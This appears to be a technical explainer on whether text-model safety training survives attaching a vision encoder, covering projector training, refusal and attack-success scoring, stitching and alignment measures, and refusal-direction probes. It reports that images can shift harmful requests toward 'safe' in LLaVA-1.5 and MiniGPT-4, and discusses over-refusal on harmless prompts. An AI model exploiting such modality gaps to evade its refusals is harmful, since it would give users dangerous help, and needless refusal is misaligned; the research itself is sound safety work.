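# Does safety training in a text model survive attaching a vision encoder?

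## How a vision encoder is joined to a safety-trained text model

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. According to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), developers still build most of these models from existing parts. They start with a large language model, a network trained to continue text, which is called the language backbone. They then add a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into a list of vectors, and a projector, a small trained layer that converts those vectors into inputs the language model can use.

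The backbone has often gone through safety training before anyone attaches an encoder. That training, normally on text alone, makes it decline harmful requests and answer honestly. These effects may not hold once image vectors enter the same network. Researchers have measured large losses in some models, and it remains an open question for each new one.

### One image, step by step

Much of the safety research uses LLaVA or its successor LLaVA-1.5, so LLaVA is a good example. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which combines the text model Vicuna with the vision encoder of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

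The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. In LLaVA-1.5 the picture measures 336 pixels on a side and each patch 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector then stretches each vector to 5,120 numbers, the length of the backbone's own word vectors. The original LLaVA did this conversion with a single matrix:

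H = W · Z

Z stands for the encoder's vectors, W for the projector's weight matrix, and H for the resulting image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network that serves the same purpose.

Text reaches the backbone in a similar form. The model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a fixed table. Image tokens have the same length as those vectors but need not match any entry in the table, which is one reason to doubt that behavior learned on text will carry over. The backbone receives both kinds in one sequence. For instance, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues placed 256 image tokens after the marker that opens the input, and the text after those, in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). The backbone then treats an image patch like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination*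 (2026) explains for the Qwen2.5-VL models.

The sequence then passes through the backbone's layers, each of which produces one vector per position, called the hidden state. Each position can draw on the positions before it, so the hidden state at the last word of a question can carry information from the picture. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model produces refusals in the same way. A deployed product may add filters, but the bare model has no separate part that vets requests, so anything that changes the hidden states can in principle change whether the model refuses.

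Newer models keep the three parts but connect them in more complex ways. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the projector merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patches into one token. Extra projectors also take features from three depths of the encoder and add them to the hidden states of the backbone's first three layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Measuring only the backbone's input would therefore miss part of what the image contributes.

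Researchers had previously joined networks through small trained maps to test whether one network can use another's representations, a method they call model stitching.

### Which weights change

Training usually runs in two stages. In the first, the developers freeze the encoder and the backbone, meaning that they leave those weights unchanged, and train only the projector on pictures with captions. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, write the quantity to minimise in a form equivalent to this:

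L₁ = −log p(caption | W · Z)

The loss is small when the backbone gives the correct caption a high probability. LLaVA's developers used 595,000 image-caption pairs, each with a short request to describe the picture. Training the projector first keeps the backbone from adapting to image tokens that are still close to noise. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) credits this with stabilising the next stage.

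The second stage is multimodal fine-tuning, on instructions about pictures and their answers:

L₂ = −log p(answer | instruction, W · Z)

The loss formula is almost unchanged, but training can now update a different set of weights, which in LLaVA includes the whole backbone. The loss is a sum with one term per answer token, because the model produces the answer token by token. Each term is conditioned on the picture, the instruction and the answer so far.

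Neither loss has a term for refusing. During the first stage, the backbone's weights are frozen, so a prompt without an image produces the same probabilities as before. During the second stage, training changes the weights to make the example answers more probable, and old refusals persist only if those changes happen not to affect them or if someone adds examples to protect them. The content of the data also matters. Liu and colleagues had a text-only GPT-4 write 158,000 examples from captions and object coordinates. For the conversational examples, they accepted only questions with definite answers, which presumably gave the model little practice in admitting that a picture does not give enough information to answer a question.

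Training recipes differ in which parts they unfreeze, and papers sometimes describe the same stage differently. Yang and colleagues describe fine-tuning as training all three parts, but LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen throughout. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to Llama-2 Chat, which Meta had already safety-trained. Their experiment is therefore the closest to the plain case of attaching a vision encoder to a safety-trained text model. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes updating every part during instruction tuning as current practice.

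| System | First stage trains | Later stages train |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (Liu and colleagues) | projector | projector, backbone |
| Llama-2 Chat with vision (Lee and colleagues) | projector | projector, backbone |
| CLIP with Gemma 2 (Venhoff and colleagues) | projector | projector |
| Qwen3-VL (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*) | projector | encoder, projector, backbone |

The scale of training has also changed. For Qwen3-VL, only the projector was trained at first, on about 67 billion tokens. The full model then trained on roughly two trillion more, with text-only data mixed in to protect language ability, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If such a model refuses a request, the refusal may have carried over from the text model or been learned in later training, and the model's replies alone cannot show which.

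Instead of placing image tokens in the text sequence, some developers insert cross-attention layers into the backbone, through which text positions look up information from the image. In *Flamingo* (2022), a DeepMind model, the original text layers stay frozen and each new layer has a gate that starts at zero, so the network behaves like the text model at first and the image's influence grows during training. Meta put a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of Llama 3, which added about 100 billion parameters to the largest version, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The backbone can also be trained in this design. *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) froze its backbone only until the new layers had stabilized, then trained everything.

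Models that train on images from the start have no finished text model to compare against, so one can ask whether their safety training covers images, but hardly whether it survived them. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Llama 4 and Gemini among these models and describes the field as moving toward this approach. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) compared early mixing of images and text with late attachment of a vision encoder, using small models and a fixed data budget. Early mixing preserved text prediction better, while late attachment gave better caption prediction. The disadvantage of late attachment for text did not shrink as models grew. They measured prediction error, which may or may not track refusals.

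### What safety training does

Safety training changes which replies a model that already follows instructions is likely to give. In supervised training, developers collect harmful requests, write suitable refusals, and train the model to reproduce them. In preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. For example, the preferred reply would refuse a request for malicious code but answer a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

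*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contrasts 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous with 200 unsafe counterparts. It sorts replies into three kinds. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, even an inaccurate one. Full refusal is a statement that the model will not answer, including replies that offer only an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time.

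Honesty is harder to define. A workable definition is that a reply is honest if it states what the model's information supports and acknowledges what that information leaves open. A model can be wrong about a fact it never learned and still be honest, but not if it presents a guess as certain or describes a dog that isn't in the picture. Because refusal concerns whether the model answers and honesty concerns what the answer contains, a model could lose one and keep the other.

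### Scoring a reply

Three rates recur in this research. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and researchers report it as the refusal rate on a harmless set. Lee and colleagues use "refusal rate" for that harmless set only. The attack success rate, which some papers call the unsafe rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a response judged harmful:

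attack success rate = (1/N) · Σ J(reply)

N is the number of requests, and J equals 1 when the judge, usually another model, labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Describing a model takes at least two of these numbers, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0 but is useless. For example, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that one text model, just after safety fine-tuning, refused 76.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 9.2% of its safe ones.

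The attack success rate also can't be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%, because some responses neither refuse nor give harmful information. For example, a model may agree to explain how to make a bomb but then give a recipe for sauce.

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for stock phrases, but this flags some helpful replies and misses some real refusals. When GPT-4 was asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, it began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and Röttger and colleagues' phrase search scored the helpful reply as a refusal. On unsafe prompts, human readers found full or partial refusals in 96.5% of replies from a 2023 Mistral model with a safety prompt, while the phrase search found them in 67% and GPT-4 as a judge in 68.5%.

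Judges have since improved. On XSTest replies, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that WildGuard, a model built for this kind of classification, matched the human consensus 96.3% of the time, against 90.0% for phrase matching. The remaining discrepancies come partly from error and partly from disagreement about how to classify replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a judge that passed a reply containing a secret password because the reply also contained a sentence declining to reveal it. Similarly, a phrase search is liable to count a disclaimer followed by the requested instructions as a refusal. The written rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count it as compliance, which seems right because the reply contains the harmful material.

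Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of scorer can matter in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, where they ran eight scorers over identical replies from text models. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. Phrase matching counted this as a successful attack because it contained no refusal phrase, though a human reader could reasonably judge it harmless. The phrase list, a common one, also includes "never" and "is not", so a harmful reply containing either counts as a refusal. Depending on the scorer, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% for an attack that rarely worked, and from 65.8% to 97.1% on the same Llama-3 replies for one that usually worked.

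A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to use the same scorer for both models, and even that may not be enough. Multimodal fine-tuning can change how a model words its replies, and a scorer that looks for the original model's apology phrases would then count reworded refusals as a loss of safety. Lee and colleagues say in their main text that they scored over-refusal by keywords, but in an appendix they say they used GPT-4, which makes their over-refusal figures harder to compare with those from other studies.

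### Four separate questions

"Does safety training survive?" covers four cases, and a model can pass one while failing another.

1. **Refusal of text alone.** The user attaches no image. With a projector design and a frozen backbone nothing can change, so any loss must come from changed weights.
2. **Refusal with an irrelevant image.** The harmful request is still fully in the text, and the picture is blank or shows, say, a landscape. A loss can now occur even with a frozen backbone, because the image tokens alter the hidden states. Researchers can check whether those states still move along the refusal direction, the difference between the average hidden states of refused and accepted text requests.
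3. **Refusal when the harm is in the picture.** The text may be innocent by itself: a photograph of banknotes, and a question about how to make these. The model has to recognise the object and connect it with the request before any learned refusal can apply. Text-only training never included such a case, so this is a test of generalisation more than of survival.
4. **Honesty.** One part concerns facts that the text model already handled, and whether it still admits uncertainty about them. The other concerns the picture, and whether the model reports only what is there and admits when it cannot tell. Refusal rates give no information about either.

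## Measure how closely image and text representations match

A refusal learned from text should carry over to an image only if the backbone processes the hidden states the image produces much as it processes those from text. Researchers can measure how similar the processing is without sending the model any harmful requests. But most of the available measures come from work on accuracy, and each omits something that matters for safety.

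### The projector as a stitching layer

Model stitching starts from two trained networks, f and g. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, write the combined network as

g>j ∘ T ∘ f≤i

An input passes through the first i layers of f, then through a small map T, then through the layers of g that come after layer j. Only T is trained, and both networks stay frozen. If the combined network performs g's task nearly as well as g does, researchers count the two representations as functionally similar.

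A vision-language model with a frozen backbone fits this definition. The vision encoder is f, the projector is T, and the backbone is g with j = 0, because image tokens enter before its first layer. In ordinary stitching, both networks accept the same input, so T has a correct target, the state that g itself would have had at layer j. But a text model has no such state for a photograph, so the projector can learn only from the text that g outputs, which is looser supervision.

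Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to compare image classifiers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned it into a number, the stitching penalty:

penalty = min over T of Loss(g>j ∘ T ∘ f≤i) − Loss(g)

The stitching penalty is how much worse a network performs when another network's early layers replace its own. The penalty was at most about 3 points of error for classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5 when one network was trained with labels and the other without. Bansal and colleagues used a simple map T to connect the two networks, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. As a check, they stitched in an untrained network, and the penalty was high.

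They also tried training all the later layers of g along with T. With this procedure, a trained and an untrained f could look equally good. Most real vision-language models have the same problem, because once multimodal fine-tuning has changed the backbone, good performance is no longer evidence that the original representations matched.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) applied the method to images and text in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They froze GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, and trained a single matrix on captions to connect it to a frozen image encoder. They tested three encoders trained with different amounts of language: CLIP used full captions, NF-ResNet-50 used category labels, and BEIT used images alone, learning to fill in hidden patches. On CIDEr, which scores overlap with human captions, CLIP reached 43.9, NF-ResNet-50 28.5 and BEIT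 18.9, against 5.0 for an untrained NF-ResNet-50. A version that also tuned the encoder and the text model scored 38.7, lower than the frozen CLIP pairing.

Given photographs of animals, the model named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet-50 and 13% with BEIT. When it was wrong, it usually named a similar animal, and its wrong answers were about as close with BEIT as with the other two encoders. BEIT's vectors apparently conveyed that an animal was small and furry but not that it was a squirrel. Some refusals depend on that kind of distinction, because a model that receives only "metal pipe with end caps" can't tell a pipe bomb from plumbing.

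### Scores that compare the vectors directly

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no projector. Take n pictures and their captions, put the picture vectors in the rows of a matrix A and the caption vectors in the rows of B, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is

CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator works out to a sum over all pairs of examples: the similarity of two pictures times the similarity of their captions. CKA is therefore high when pictures that lie close together have captions that lie close together. It equals 1 when the two arrangements are the same up to rotation and overall scale. The two kinds of vector may differ in length, which makes CKA usable before anyone has attached anything.

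Some theory supports using CKA this way. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper bound on a stitched network's error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. But CKA also responds to irrelevant differences. Bansal and colleagues point out that appending a thousand random numbers to every vector lowers the score, although a stitching layer could ignore them. The scale is also hard to interpret, because nobody can say how much a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 matters. When Balogh and Jelasity used CKA to find the corresponding layers of separately trained networks, it was right 96% of the time for one convolutional design but only 35% for a small vision transformer, the type of network most current encoders use.

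The choice of vectors also affects the result. To compare separately trained vision and language models, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) averages the language model's vectors over all tokens of a caption, scores every pairing of layers, and keeps the highest score. Using only the caption's last token gave no strong signal. This is a little worrying because a model produces the first word of a refusal from the vector at the last position, which may not match even when the averages do.

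Coarse agreement seems to be common. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports good alignment between most of the vision and language models it tested, on every dataset, without using any matched image-caption pairs. So one should roughly expect a fairly good CKA score for a new encoder, and a low score is more informative.

Once a projector exists, image and text tokens have the same length and one can compare them inside the backbone. The simplest way is a cosine at each layer k:

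cosₖ = (v̄ₖ · t̄ₖ) / (‖v̄ₖ‖ · ‖t̄ₖ‖)

Here v̄ₖ is the average hidden state at image positions and t̄ₖ the average at text positions. This measure takes minutes to compute and shows at which layers the two point in similar directions, but it ignores vector length. *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a large difference in length between image and text tokens in early layers. The backbone adds each layer's output to its input, so that difference persists and alters the direction of later states.

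Their Modality Integration Rate (MIR) keeps the difference. At each layer they multiply all tokens by one factor, chosen so that text tokens have an average length of 1, and remove outliers. They then treat the image tokens and the text tokens as two clouds of points, and add up the Fréchet distance between the clouds over all layers:

MIR = log Σₖ [ ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Cᵥ + Cₜ − 2(CᵥCₜ)^½) ]

For each layer k, μᵥ and μₜ are the means of the image and text representations, Cᵥ and Cₜ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the representations spread around those means, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second grows as the covariance matrices become more different. A lower MIR means a smaller modality gap, which is the distance between the model's image and text representations. In most of the models examined, the gap was widest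 in the first layers and closed towards the middle layers.

Across variants of LLaVA-1.5, a lower MIR after the first training stage generally went with better benchmark results after fine-tuning. MIR is useful for ranking the variants but a poor guide to how much their scores differ. Replacing a one-layer projector with a two-layer one lowered MIR by 0.27 and raised the benchmark average by 0.3 points. Replacing it with a Q-Former, a more elaborate connector, raised MIR by 0.22 and lowered the average by almost 10 points.

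Two properties limit what MIR can contribute to a safety prediction. It barely changes when the text has nothing to do with the pictures, so it measures whether image tokens look like text tokens in general, and would not notice if every dog landed near "cat". And the lowest values in one comparison came from training the backbone as well, which brought MIR from 3.00 down to 2.66. That closes the gap partly by changing the weights that hold the refusals. For the question of what survives, MIR comparisons make most sense between projectors on the same frozen backbone. (Whether a wider gap goes with more unsafe replies is a separate, empirical matter.)

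| Measure | What it needs | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | pictures with matching captions, no projector | choosing an encoder before attachment |
| Layer-wise cosine | the combined model, any pictures and text | a quick look at which layers differ |
| MIR | the combined model, any pictures and text | ranking projectors on one frozen backbone |
| Stitching penalty | a trained map between frozen networks | showing that two representations do not fit |

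### Which text features a picture activates

A sparse autoencoder can show which concepts the backbone represents when given a picture, which none of these scores can do. It rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few interpretable features. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for several text models, with a short description of what each feature responds to.

Venhoff and colleagues designed their experiment around such a tool. Because they trained only the linear projector between CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it, autoencoders trained on Gemma's text activations still applied. For each layer they computed two quantities over the N image tokens:

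E = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − SAE(vᵢ)‖²

S = (1/(N·d)) Σᵢ (number of features active in vᵢ)

The hidden state of image token i is vᵢ, SAE(vᵢ) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and d is the number of features available. A high E means text features cannot combine to reconstruct the image token, and a high S means the attempt takes far more features than reconstructing a word would. The third measure takes the three most active features in each picture, excluding those that respond to almost anything, and has GPT-4o judge whether any of their descriptions match something in the picture. The first two measures used 5,000 examples and the third used 1,000, with text-only versions of the same content as a baseline.

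All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the image tokens fit Gemma's text features poorly, even though the projector's only function was to produce inputs Gemma could use. The model still worked. It scored 72.6% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. LLaVA-1.5, which has a larger, fine-tuned backbone, scored 87%.

Images turn into text-like features about two-thirds of the way through some models, but not all. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements with three encoders and three backbones. Both sizes of Gemma 2 again showed late convergence, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed none. Its image tokens had high error and too many active features at every layer, and the rate of matching descriptions stayed low throughout.

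Yet the Llama version could still process images effectively, scoring 76.6% on POPE with the DINOv2 encoder, the same as the smaller Gemma. Part of the contrast could come from the autoencoders, since a different project trained Llama's. If it doesn't, a frozen backbone can make good use of image tokens that its own text features describe poorly, and we can infer little from a model's ability to describe pictures about whether images will trigger behaviour it learned from text.

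Kravets and colleagues then added a term to the projector's training:

L = L_text + (1/|M|) Σₗ ‖SAEₗ(vₗ) − vₗ‖²

L_text is the usual loss on the answer's words, and M is a set of layers, here the first five. The extra term penalises image tokens that text features cannot reconstruct. With this term, the reconstruction error and sparsity of image tokens matched those of text tokens from the first layer, in all the backbones including Llama. The share of images with a matching feature description roughly tripled for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2b.

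The training partly accounts for that result, since it minimised the same error that the test measured. In a separate, more convincing experiment, the researchers added a text feature to the image tokens covering one object, such as "dog" where the picture showed a cat. A judge then scored from 0 to 2 whether the description changed accordingly and the rest of the scene stayed the same. With DINOv2 the average was 1.46, compared with 0.06 for a projector trained without the extra term. With CLIP it was only 0.18, because CLIP tends to store information about an object in patches away from the object, where the edits didn't reach. A close match by the autoencoder's measures therefore does not guarantee that a direction learned from text will work when applied to image tokens.

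Accuracy on GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes, rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama with DINOv2 but fell from 49.6% to 44.2% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with CLIP. The benchmarks contain no harmful requests. It seems plausible that image tokens built from text features would more readily trigger refusals learned from text, but that is a guess.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann et al., 2025) studied LLaVA-Next, which has a fine-tuned Vicuna backbone, by setting the hidden states at all image positions to zero at one layer and checking the resulting descriptions. Doing this at an early layer ruined the descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 had almost no effect on their coherence. By then the model had apparently moved the information it needed into the text positions. If Gemma works the same way, the convergence at layer 18 happens at image positions the model mostly no longer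 uses.

Rajaram and colleagues also tried to change what the model detected in an image by adding vectors to the image tokens. Vectors computed from other images worked, but those computed from text did no better than random ones. A test of whether an image moves the model along its refusal direction should therefore measure at the text positions after the image as well as at the image tokens.

### Why a working stitch is weak evidence

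Balogh and Jelasity compared two ways of training the map T. Direct matching minimises ‖T(f≤i(x)) − g≤j(x)‖, the distance between T's output and g's state at layer j. Task loss matching minimises only the final error, so T's output doesn't have to resemble that state. As an easy test, they used each method to find the most similar layer to a given layer within the same network, which should always be the layer itself. Direct matching identified the correct layer every time, while task loss matching did so 64% of the time for one design and 24% for another.

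This happened because task loss matching had produced states unlike any g normally has, which happened to push g towards the right label anyway. Detectors trained to spot unusual states could often separate them completely from normal ones. The experiments used small classifiers of small pictures, and Balogh and Jelasity say they don't know how far the problem extends. Still, ordinary projector training is task loss matching. Safety training shaped the backbone's behaviour on states that text produces, and there is little reason to expect it to refuse on states far outside that range. Task loss matching can still show a mismatch, because if even this method cannot make two networks work together, their representations do not fit.

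Doubts about stitching began earlier, when *Model Stitching* (2022) reported unexpectedly high accuracy in small networks, and later work has strengthened them. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched clustered random noise into networks trained to classify images. The noise carried no information about any picture, so the map presumably only had to assign each cluster to a label. A high classification score after stitching is therefore weak evidence that two representations match. This criticism applies less strongly to projectors because captioning is harder to fake, as the score of 5.0 for Merullo and colleagues' untrained encoder suggests.

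*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces the problem to invariances, the input changes that do not affect a network's response. Two networks that rely on different cues can stitch together well because the usual procedure never tests what each one ignores. Suppose an encoder gives nearly the same vectors to a toy gun and a real one. The model will correctly caption both as "a gun on a table", but no projector can recover the difference. The proposed remedy is to train the map so that every layer of g from the stitch to the second-to-last behaves as it normally would. For a text backbone, this again requires a reference state, which does not exist for images unless a caption is used as a stand-in.

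Early stitches pose a further difficulty. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined large vision encoders to each other. Even when T matched the target almost perfectly at the stitch, the frozen layers after it magnified the small remaining error, especially when the stitch was early. Training T on the task alone also failed with early stitches. With a stitch at layer 2 of 24, the combined network classified 25.1% of test images correctly, while a simple classifier on either encoder's own output got at least 46.7%. Training T to reproduce the target's final output raised the combined network's accuracy to about 51%. A projector feeds the backbone at its input, the earliest possible point, so a close match there guarantees little about the layers that determine whether the model refuses.

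This is compatible with the finding that the gap between image and text narrows with depth, because the two results concern different distances. Mai and colleagues measured how far a state was from the correct state for that particular picture, whereas MIR measures whether image tokens resemble text at all. An image token can resemble ordinary text and still be the wrong text for the picture.

The most basic limitation is arithmetic. If a share p of inputs calls for some rare behaviour, the average loss is

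L = (1 − p) · L_common + p · L_rare

A set of captions contains no refusals, so two projectors can have identical caption scores no matter how differently the model handles harmful requests with each one.

Caption quality can fail to predict even behaviours much closer to captioning, such as answering questions about a picture. In the study by Merullo and colleagues, captions made with BEIT were far better than those made with an untrained encoder. But after four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7% of questions correctly with BEIT's image tokens and 37.0% with no picture. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several projector designs, all trained on the same captions to connect the same frozen DINOv2 and Vicuna. A design that merges neighbouring patches had a caption score of 0.51 but correctly answered only 57% of POPE's yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present,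 not much better than guessing. A convolutional design had a caption score of only 0.23 but answered 74% correctly.

The problem also occurs between text models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched together two models from the Gemma 2 family and used the map to transfer directions that switch the language of a reply. The transferred directions worked well for some languages and hardly worked for others, with few cases in between, even though both models came from the same family and read the same kind of input. Refusal could also transfer well or hardly at all, and an overall score for the stitch would look the same in either case.

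## Check whether images reach the model's refusal signal

A projector can do well on general measures of fit and still pass on images in a form that never triggers a refusal. A more direct check is to find how the backbone's hidden state changes when it refuses a text request, then test whether harmful requests with images produce the same change. Researchers have tried this on several models, and their results seem to conflict, probably in good part because their methods differed. In two older models, adding an image made harmful requests look safe, while in three newer ones, every image, harmful or not, seemed to lean towards refusal.

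### The refusal direction

To compute the refusal direction, average the hidden states of refused and accepted text requests separately, at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

d = μ_refused − μ_accepted

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts, and kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They read the hidden state at the last input token and computed a separate refusal direction for each layer.

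Projecting a new request onto the direction measures how far its hidden state h(x) lies along it:

p(x) = h(x) · d / ‖d‖

The raw number is hard to interpret because its zero point has no particular meaning. It helps to rescale it so that the average accepted text request scores 0 and the average refused one scores 1:

position(x) = (h(x) − μ_accepted) · d / ‖d‖²

A request with a picture can then go on the same scale. Parts of the hidden state perpendicular to d don't affect its position, and these ideally include most of what the picture shows.

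In text models the direction can cause refusals, since adding it to the hidden states of harmless prompts makes a model refuse them, as Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *HARC*. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a direction for each of several categories of request and argues that refusal involves more than one. A direction computed from requests about weapons may therefore poorly predict how the model handles medical ones.

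### Pictures made harmful requests look safe

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected harmful and harmless requests, each with a related picture, and made a text-only twin of each one by replacing the picture with a caption. They then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that take the hidden state at the last token and label the request safe or unsafe. In the middle layers, the probes' accuracy was roughly as follows:

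| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text | text | 90% |
| images with text | images with text | 65% |
| text | images with text | 60% |

The text probe labelled about 95% of the harmless image requests safe, but it also labelled about 70% of the harmful ones safe.

The 65% is arguably the worse result. If images had only shifted every hidden state by the same amount, a newly trained probe could have shifted its boundary to match and scored about 90% again. In these two models, the hidden states for harmful and harmless image requests partly overlapped. Moving a probe to a different kind of input doesn't always cause a large loss. When Chen and colleagues used a linear map to transfer probes between two small text models, the transferred probes did about as well as ones trained directly on the second model.

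The 90% for text may be inflated, though. A captioning model that could see the request wrote the captions, so they may name a dangerous object more plainly than the picture shows it. A probe can also score well by detecting telltale words. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.96 to 0.98 at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), as long as the test prompts resembled the training prompts. Part of the fall from 90% to 65% could therefore come from losing those words.

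Zou and colleagues also measured how pictures moved the hidden states:

m = μ(request with picture) − μ(request with caption)

s = μ(harmless text) − μ(harmful text)

The vector s points towards "safe", roughly opposite to the refusal direction. The cosine between m and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that got a harmful answer and below 0.2 for those that didn't. Blank pictures also produced a movement towards "safe", so the picture's content can't be the only cause. The difference in cosine is consistent with the movement causing the failures but doesn't establish it, because the researchers sorted the requests by outcome before averaging, and the two groups could differ in other ways, such as topic.

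### Pictures seemed to lean towards refusal

D'Incà and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. They asked the models to caption safe and unsafe pictures and measured the cosine between each hidden state and the refusal direction computed from text. Both kinds of picture leaned towards refusal. To see whether the direction still told them apart, the researchers computed a separation score:

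Sep = average cos(h, d) for unsafe pictures − average cos(h, d) for safe pictures

The separation score was close to zero for Gemma3 and only slightly higher for the other two models. The researchers then gave the models plain pictures in random colours, averaged the resulting hidden states, and subtracted that average from the hidden state for each real picture. After the subtraction, unsafe pictures fell closer to refused text and safe ones closer to accepted text, and the score rose in all three models.

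The subtraction can't have added any information about safety. If c is the average for the coloured pictures, then

(h_unsafe − c) · d − (h_safe − c) · d = h_unsafe · d − h_safe · d

Removing the large component that all the pictures share doesn't change the gap between unsafe and safe pictures along the refusal direction. The score rises largely because a cosine divides by the length of the vector, and the vectors are much shorter without that component. So unsafe and safe pictures already differed along a direction learned from text, but the shared component had hidden the difference.

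This is more encouraging than the result for LLaVA, where even a retrained probe did poorly. But it doesn't show that the original safety training survived, because Qwen3-VL could have learned to distinguish safe from unsafe pictures during its later training on images.

### Why the two results disagree

| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma3 4B, InternVL 3.5 8B |
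| Task | answer a request about a related picture | caption a picture |
| Direction computed from | harmful and harmless text | refused and accepted text |
| Quantity measured | movement away from the same request with a caption | angle between the hidden state and the direction |
| Result | towards "safe" | towards refusal |

The quantities in the fourth row can give opposite results for the same request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average projection onto the refusal direction is 4 for accepted text and 10 for refused text. A harmful request projects to 9 with a caption and to 5 with the picture itself, so replacing the caption with the picture moves the request 4 units towards "safe". But the projection is still positive, so the cosine with the refusal direction is positive too, which by that measure indicates refusal. The cosine would also be positive for ordinary accepted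 text, with its average projection of 4.

How the newer models behaved supports this explanation. When D'Incà and colleagues asked for captions without any intervention, the three models refused at most 0.5% of the safe pictures and between 11% and 18% of the unsafe ones. If the pictures had really brought the models close to refusing, one would expect many more refusals. (Captioning an unsafe picture may not call for a refusal at all, so the second figure is hard to judge.)

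*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places requests to Qwen3-VL on a scale between fixed harmless and harmful reference prompts, and its result also looks more like the older one. When users asked the model to locate something in a picture, harmful requests averaged 0.23 and benign ones 0.15, which are close together and near the harmless end. The task was different from captioning, so this is only a partial check on D'Incà and colleagues' result, but it makes it unlikely that newer models simply reversed the direction of the shift.

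The age of the models probably also matters because LLaVA-1.5 was weak at refusing even in text. D'Incà and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version refused only 33 of their 100 harmful prompts. Zou and colleagues computed their direction from harmful and harmless requests, whether or not the model refused them, so in a model like LLaVA-1.5 the direction may reflect the subject of the request more than any tendency to refuse.

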